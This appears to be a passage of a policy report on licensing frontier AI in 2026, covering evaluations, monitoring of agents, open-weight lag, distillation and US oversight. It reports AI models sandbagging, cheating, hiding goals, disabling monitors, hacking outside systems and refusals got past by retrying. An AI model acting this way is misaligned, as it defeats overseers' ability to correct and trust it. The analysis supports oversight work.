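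Tests of a model's abilities can give firmer reassurance than tests of its behavior. If a model can't copy itself to another server even when researchers ask it to and help it, officials don't need to know whether it would try on its own. The main argument for releasing earlier models has been that they lacked such abilities, but that argument is weakening. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its tests of self-replication skills in simplified settings had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Once a model has the ability, officials have to rely on its behavior or on the safeguards around it.

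### Abilities are getting harder to measure

Capability tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

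To set the difficulty of a task, METR has to pay skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At the current rate of progress, models would go from a 27-hour horizon to a 32-hour horizon in less than a month.

The trend in time horizons is known more precisely than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how METR's analysis treats uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But systematic errors in those human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could therefore have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate,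 models take more than four months to improve by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is of limited use to an authority that has to rule on one model by a fixed date.

Work with no checkable answer is even harder to score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year ago were clearly below it.

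In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An authority that relied on benchmarks alone might therefore refuse to license models that were much less capable than their scores suggested. The comparison is less reassuring about hacking, because it is easy to check whether an attack worked, and hacking therefore resembles the tasks that models do best. Hacking is also one of the skills a model would need in order to escape.

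Better access doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) At the low end, a year of progress at the old pace takes about nine months, and at the high end it takes four. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected no more than 1.3 for the year.

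METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A licensing authority could demand the full evidence by law, but would still have to interpret it.

### Looking inside the model

If behavior in tests proves little, officials could ask why the model behaved as it did. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The system found many cases of cheating, and its review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything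 might make the results misleading.

METR's conclusion depended on OpenAI answering truthfully and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it was doing. A licensing law would make developers' answers more reliable, because it could punish false statements and let officials inspect the records behind them. It could also require developers to keep the reasoning readable, but it couldn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

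Interpretability researchers try to avoid this dependence by studying the numbers inside a model as it runs. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This is encouraging for an authority that can demand full access, and it suggests that officials limited to ordinary use of a model could miss a great deal. But the researchers had planted the goal themselves, so they could tell when a team had succeeded. A team that finds nothing in a new frontier model can't tell whether it has missed something.

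Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, which ControlAI's scheme would require. The developer might argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that the safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The claim about ability gets harder to defend as models improve, and no method can yet establish that a model wouldn't try. The claim about safeguards is easier to test, because a team of attackers can use the model itself to try to get past them. An authority could accept that claim without resolving what the model would do without the safeguards, but it would then be licensing the developer's precautions more than the model.

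The FRONTIER Act is an example of a law that relies on better methods than anyone has. Before Commerce licenses a verification organization, it must find every element of the organization's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. A strict reading could rule out every applicant once models are capable enough. Officials would more likely approve the best plan available, and the public might then take the license as proof that the method works.

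### Models at work before release

A deployment license applies when a model reaches customers, but by then the developer may have been using it for months. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude carried out most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

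IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated they were. Because Claude graded its own work, the exact percentage is somewhat doubtful, but a rise from under 1% in six months is too large for a moderate grading error to explain.

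Internal use creates a separate risk. A model that helps write training code or monitoring software can affect its successor before any official has seen either model. If the model tends to work around restrictions, that tendency may matter most inside the company that built it.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the rate of improvement has hardly changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. An authority that first sees a model when its developer applies to release it would have an outdated picture of what the company can do.

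A license for internal use would come earlier, but it is awkward to define because engineers often try out partly trained versions, and a company may produce many of them each week. The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the developer but requires its published safety framework to describe how it reviews test results before deciding whether to use a model internally. An authority could instead require approval only before a model gets certain powers, such as permission to change training code or the systems that monitor the model. Engineers could then experiment without approval, while officials focused on the uses that could make a model hard to correct.

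### Monitoring instead of a forecast

Supporters of licensing can reply that officials don't need to predict how a model will behave if the license carries conditions such as monitoring, incident reports and a power to stop the model. Like a driver's license, it wouldn't guarantee safety, but the state could withdraw it after bad behavior.

This reply deals well with the shortage of test data, because a billion real decisions a month can reveal a failure that 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful once in every 10 million decisions. Testers who ran 10,000 trials would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it. At Anthropic's volume, the model would make about 100 attempts a month. A monitor that caught 95% of them would give the company about 95 warnings and let about five attempts through. The warnings would also come from real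 work inside the company, before any release.

Anthropic already runs a system of this kind. It screens every action that Anthropic's agents propose, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so it ranks highest. Human oversight therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system ranks the right transcripts highest, and a licensing authority would have to test the monitor almost as carefully as the model. It could plant known examples of bad behavior among the transcripts and count how many reach a person.

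Outside evaluators would make the arrangement less dependent on the developer, which matters because Anthropic was slow to find the police tip. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei says this work has begun. Anthropic can end it at any time, but a license condition would bind both the company and its competitors.

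The law would also have to define which incidents developers must report. Under the FRONTIER Act, these include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. A broader duty to report every attempt to disable monitoring would produce more false alarms, but it would let officials see a pattern across companies that no single developer could see.

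Monitoring works best if small failures come before large ones. If a model's first serious failure is irreversible, or if the model behaves well until it can act without interference, a long record of good behavior gives little protection. An order to stop also works only on machines the developer controls, so Barnett's point about copies applies here too. The reply therefore largely answers the complaint that officials can't foresee ordinary misbehavior, but it leaves them exposed to the rare case that most worries supporters of licensing.

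More time would help with that case. A license could provide some of that time by allowing each increase in a model's powers only after a period of monitored use at the previous level.

Officials would also have to be willing to stop a model. With Claude involved in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, an order to switch it off would halt most of the company's work, and the evidence for such an order would often be ambiguous. The license should therefore state in advance which observations require a stop. For example, if engineers find that a model has disabled part of its monitoring, the license could require the company to suspend the model's access to training code that day and investigate what it was doing afterwards.

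## Can licensing keep restricted capabilities out of reach?

An order to stop a model protects the public only while nobody else has a model with the same capabilities. In late 2026, that protection usually lasts only months, because other developers catch up, publish what they have built, or copy the model.

### How a refused capability comes back

Other American developers are often the first to catch up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranks both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. A licensing law can deal with this, since officials can refuse licenses to both companies. The June order named only Anthropic, so GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

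A foreign developer doesn't need an American license to train or release a model at home. The US government can slow the developer by restricting chips but can't order it to stop. If the developer publishes the weights, people whom neither government would have approved can also get the capability. The model's built-in refusals then offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

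Distillation and theft both depend on access to the American model, so an American license can do more to prevent them. For example, it could require stronger security for the weights or limit how many answers one customer can collect.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind an open-weight model was when its weights became public by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

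The lag therefore grows by a day every day until the next strong release, when it suddenly shrinks. Officials who want to know how long refusing a license will keep a capability out of reach should look mainly at the lag on release day.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a seven-month-old one on the networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are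 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind the closed or US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
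| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | General ability, all Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, or eight points on its index, but it also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take nearly seven months. Scores rise in jumps, so a gap in points can't be converted precisely into a gap in time. The estimates also depend on which tests are used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. Raschka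 also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the followers are further behind those private models than behind the models on sale.

In June, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone could download 148 days after that release, performs about as well on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), although neither model completed the hardest network. If Commerce had kept its order in force, by early November it would have been withholding from foreign customers a level of hacking ability that they could get from Moonshot for free.

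### What would 60 days buy?

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at hacking, and an authority makes it wait 60 days before releasing the model to the public. Selected defenders can use it from the first day to find and fix flaws in important software. Followers would normally publish an equivalent open-weight model some months after the public release. The delay holds them back only to the extent that they depend on the American model, for instance by training on its answers. Counting from the day the developer would otherwise have released the model:

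arrival of the open-weight equivalent = normal lag + (share of the delay passed on × 60 days)

| Normal lag | Followers work independently | Half of the delay passed on | All of the delay passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | Day 64 | Day 94 | Day 124 |
| 120 days | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| 200 days | Day 200 | Day 230 | Day 260 |

If the followers work independently, the delay doesn't postpone the open-weight model. It does keep criminals from trying to get around the American model's safeguards for the first 60 days. With a 64-day lag, they would have an equivalent model without safeguards four days after the public release.

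Defenders get most of their time from the lag, but they can use that time only if they get early access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If an order also shuts out defenders, they can't use the time it gives them. AISI lost access under the June order while it was testing the restricted models.

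The benefit of the extra days depends on how fast people install fixes. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, about 6% are still vulnerable after 120 days and under 2% after 180. If fixing half takes six months, which may be closer to the truth for old hospital equipment, 63% are still vulnerable after 120 days and 50% after 180. The slow group gains more from a 60-day extension, but half of its computers are still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives.

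Fixes can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. It worked out from them how to attack six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver their fixes, not just write them, before such a model is available.

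This calculation applies to misuse. If the danger is instead that a model resists correction, the time helps only if researchers find a remedy and the followers adopt it. The leading developer could publish the remedy, but a license can't make a company in another country use it.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

How far a delay also holds back Chinese developers depends heavily on how much they learn from American models. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies described it as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

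The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that Moonshot collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models for its Kimi models, and that Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fake accounts, resellers that removed identifying information, and proxy services that hid where requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning that the developer hides.

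Billions of tokens are cheap compared with a training run. At $25 per million tokens, 5 billion would cost $125,000. Five billion tokens is a tiny share of the trillions a large model trains on, but worked answers to hard problems are far more useful for training, per token, than ordinary web pages.

In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says the accusations have no factual or legal basis. It calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and says American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accuses the US government of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' unfair contract terms. The ministry threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies, but offers to discuss the matter in the two governments' planned dialogue on AI.

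An earlier ministry statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same tension. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that the practice was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

There is good evidence that some distillation takes place. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. They published this work openly. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competitors.

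The importance of distillation is harder to establish. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The table's middle column, which assumes that half of the delay reaches the followers, is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the share.

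A license could require developers to verify customers who buy answers in bulk. A ban based on nationality would work less well, because the fake accounts and proxies described in the advisory can also hide a customer's nationality. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

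### Stolen weights

Theft can eliminate the lag, because a thief gets the finished model. Mahmood, a witness at a House committee hearing in April 2026, listed theft and espionage among the continuing threats to American AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls the best-known criminal case, a 2024 indictment that accused a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case mainly concerned the design of Google's AI computing systems, so it shows what an insider can take but offers little evidence of how well anyone guards a model.

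Outsiders know much less about weight security than about benchmark scores. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five security levels by how capable an attacker each could withstand. According to the report, companies would need government help to reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Developers have strengthened their defenses in the more than two years since that assessment, but a company's own description of its precautions doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could get past them.

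Licensing can do more against theft of model weights than against foreign competition, because the servers that hold them are in the United States. An authority could refuse permission to train until hired attackers had tried and failed to steal the weights. It could also extend the security conditions in the old export control entry for weights to copies that developers keep in the United States, which the entry did not cover.

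Better security delays the spread of a capability less when other developers are close behind. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone steals a model, the chance of a theft is about 19% over four months and about 51% over 14 months, the widest gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. If open-weight models lag by four months, a thief gains at most four months over waiting for an equivalent. But the closed model may be harder to replace than benchmarks suggest, and thieves can take a model that the developer never meant to release.

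### Restraint without an American license

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, although no American official could have required it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

Removing material from training data suits an open-weight model better than adding refusals, because a user can quickly train refusals away but would have to teach the model the missing material. The removal had only a modest effect, though. The model failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have, but it still did far better than its predecessor. Its performance on AISI's networks suggests that much of the ability to hack comes from general skill at programming and planning, which Moonshot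 had strong reasons to keep.

Z.ai was less careful. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. Someone who wants an unrestricted model will choose the least careful developer, so Moonshot's restraint protects the public only if companies like Z.ai show the same restraint.

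American policy has mostly left this route open. Washington debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far. A ban would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, which trails the best Chinese open-weight model by about three months, but it couldn't have made the Chinese company Moonshot withdraw Kimi.

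### What controls cost among allies

Critics of export controls argue that they can't stop a capability from spreading and mainly influence who other countries buy it from. The lag figures lend this argument considerable support. A hospital in Europe or a bank in India that builds on a closed American model now knows that Washington can switch the model off with one letter, even one about someone else's conduct. A downloaded model may be weaker, but no foreign official can take it away. AISI, whose government is among the closest US allies, counts this as a benefit of open weights, because a provider can't change or retire a model that users hold themselves.

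Chinese models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. A foreign customer who switches to a Chinese model out of caution may save money, and might not switch back when the order ends.

Some countries are building their own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Such projects help a country keep control of its data and serve its own languages, but they don't put it at the frontier, because the largest training runs still depend mostly on American-designed chips. Over the next few years, allies that distrust Washington are therefore more likely to run Chinese open-weight models than to build comparable models themselves.

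Losing customers would weaken licensing. If American licenses covered most of the models used worldwide, a condition on monitoring or shutdown would have effects far beyond the United States. Each customer who leaves reduces that influence. The damage depends on how officials use their power. A narrow rule with a published reason and an exemption for allied defenders would damage trust much less than the June order did.

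### Spending a lead on caution

Supporters of controls can accept that capabilities will spread and still value a lead of months, because it gives American developers room to slow down, as in Amodei's plan. The lag estimates give a rough limit on how long those developers could wait without losing the lead. Suppose each wait delays the next American model by 60 days, the waits don't overlap, and Chinese developers continue at their normal pace. A lead of seven months, or about 213 days, would allow three waits with about a month left over, while a lead of 64 days would allow one wait with four days left over. For someone who thinks the lead itself protects the public, a policy that makes sense with a seven-month lead would be reckless with a 64-day lead.

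If distillation is as important as the US agencies say, the American lead would last longer. When an American developer waits, the companies that copy it must also wait for anything they can't work out themselves. If each wait delayed them by half as long, a 60-day wait would shorten the lead by only 30 days, and a seven-month lead would last through seven waits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). People often use that kind of argument to oppose slowing down, but if Chinese developers depend on American models, as officials say, the United States could slow down at less risk than it fears.

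The argument works only for models that are available to copy. If American companies keep using a stronger model internally while they wait to release it, followers can't distill it, and the private lead may even grow. If the companies also delayed internal use, they would lose more of their lead.

### Could two governments check each other's licenses?

A lead would matter less if China held back its developers too. The two governments have discussed AI repeatedly this year, mostly in general terms. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping called for safety coordination and for AI to remain under human control, while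 Trump opposed global regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed on minimum guardrails but did not settle on a definition of superintelligence.

The most specific promise was about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI makes, and no major operation launched without a human. Neither side could easily check this, because no one outside the command center can tell whether an officer studies a machine's recommendations or approves each one within a second.

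Large training runs are easier to check because they need so many chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a full account of its training, and inspectors would rerun short pieces of it to see whether the results matched the records. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips:

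chance of catching a secret run = 1 − (1 − share of chips used in it)^(chips inspected)

If a country has declared a million chips and a secret run uses 50,000 of them, inspecting 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. The method fails if the run uses chips that the country never declared, such as ones it smuggled in or made itself. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centers, using records of power use, construction and chip production. Both countries would have to let a rival's inspectors near some of their most valuable secrets. American companies worried about theft would object at least as strongly as Chinese ones.

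Even if two governments could inspect each other's training runs perfectly, they couldn't verify the harder part of licensing, which is judging whether a model accepts correction and refusing it a license if it doesn't. Each would have to trust the other to do this, and they might disagree in good faith about the same test results. In practice, inspectors would also miss most distillation, other small training runs and internal use.

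Published weights are much easier to check. An American tester can download a Chinese model on the day of its release and measure its capabilities, as AISI and CAISI already do, and a Chinese tester can do the same with Ergo. The two governments could agree to block the publication of any model that scores above a set level on shared hacking tests. Each could detect a violation within days without inspecting the other's data centers, but by then it would be too late to recall the model. China's draft export controls seem to require permission for some first releases, so Beijing may soon have the legal means to keep such an agreement.

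China might not want to restrict open-weight models. Chinese companies use them to reach customers whom American companies and officials shut out, and the commerce ministry presents them as proof that China shares its technology while the United States hoards its own. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, perhaps easier access to chips. Trump would then have to give up part of the American lead in exchange for the kind of rules he has so far opposed.

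## Who controls the licensing authority?

The better a licensing authority can enforce its refusals, the more harm its officials can do by misusing them. The argument for licensing therefore depends on the authority using its power to keep AI under human control and being accountable for how it does so. In the summer of 2026, American officials began to influence when companies released frontier models to the public, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Their conduct is the best available evidence of how such an authority might behave.

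### A voluntary review with a classified test

According to The Next Web, a draft order for President Trump to sign would have required a 90-day review of frontier models before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate them. On May 21 Trump called off the signing ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, is much milder. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary process for developers. The test would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary process, a developer could ask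 whether its unreleased model was covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help them choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

Those 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have exclusive access, so a participating developer could wait well over a month before selling the model widely.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore didn't violate the order's text when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later. The Center for American Progress calls the order and the department's action a "stark contradiction", which is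 fair as a description of their spirit. But even if officials had openly ignored section 3(c), Anthropic could not have sued over it, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The order also has little to do with control over AI systems. The classified test measures hacking, so a model that resisted shutdown would be covered only if it could also hack well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Yet on June 5 Trump signed a memorandum requiring the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The June 2 order does not make officials check whether a model is controllable when they review it for everyone else.

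### GPT-5.6 waits for clearance

By June 24, before the 60 days had passed, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government and attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

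The delay was short, at twelve days, and OpenAI's partners could use the model in the meantime. But the framework for these reviews was not due until August 1, so OpenAI was waiting for approval under a procedure that officials were still writing. Outsiders could not tell what the officials were checking or what satisfied them by July 8.

### A rulebook that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On August 4, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to take part.

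Some of the contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies would submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

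According to leaked details of the framework, a model under review would stay in a high-security environment where "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, which even the FRONTIER Act would not do without an emergency. But the executive order also called for protection against insiders while the government has a model, so the limit might apply to government employees. Without the framework's text, the public can't tell whether officials restrict developers' internal use of the most powerful models or only guard the government's copies.

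In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The White House had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unanswered questions, including whether a developer may share a covered model with foreign governments. That question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which the June order excluded.

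### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Trump responded by asking the industry to police itself. On September 29, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

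*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems.

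The accord focuses more on control over AI systems than the June executive order does, but it gives no official a role in enforcing that control. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and said models would mostly do good. For cases where they don't, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that mislead the public about safety.

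On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the staff who run the controls is a good remedy for that, provided the company wants a remedy. The value of the outside audits depends on the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?", Desai (2026) finds a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is fair because no agency licenses AI auditors, so each developer can largely decide who counts as independent.

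The signatories already disagree about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The text allows for later laws, but Trump opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked. On December 1, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

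### Is it a licensing system?

The administration says all of this is voluntary. It can point to the mandatory draft that Trump rejected, to section 3(c), and to an accord that creates no legal duties. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt.

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how incentives can make a voluntary system compulsory. Officials help choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part a commercial advantage. A developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking, because the test is classified. Developers could instead decline to take part and make the framework irrelevant, but Reddy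 thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic. The head of BIS made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he told Congress that the agency had tools to restrict the model of a developer that stayed out.

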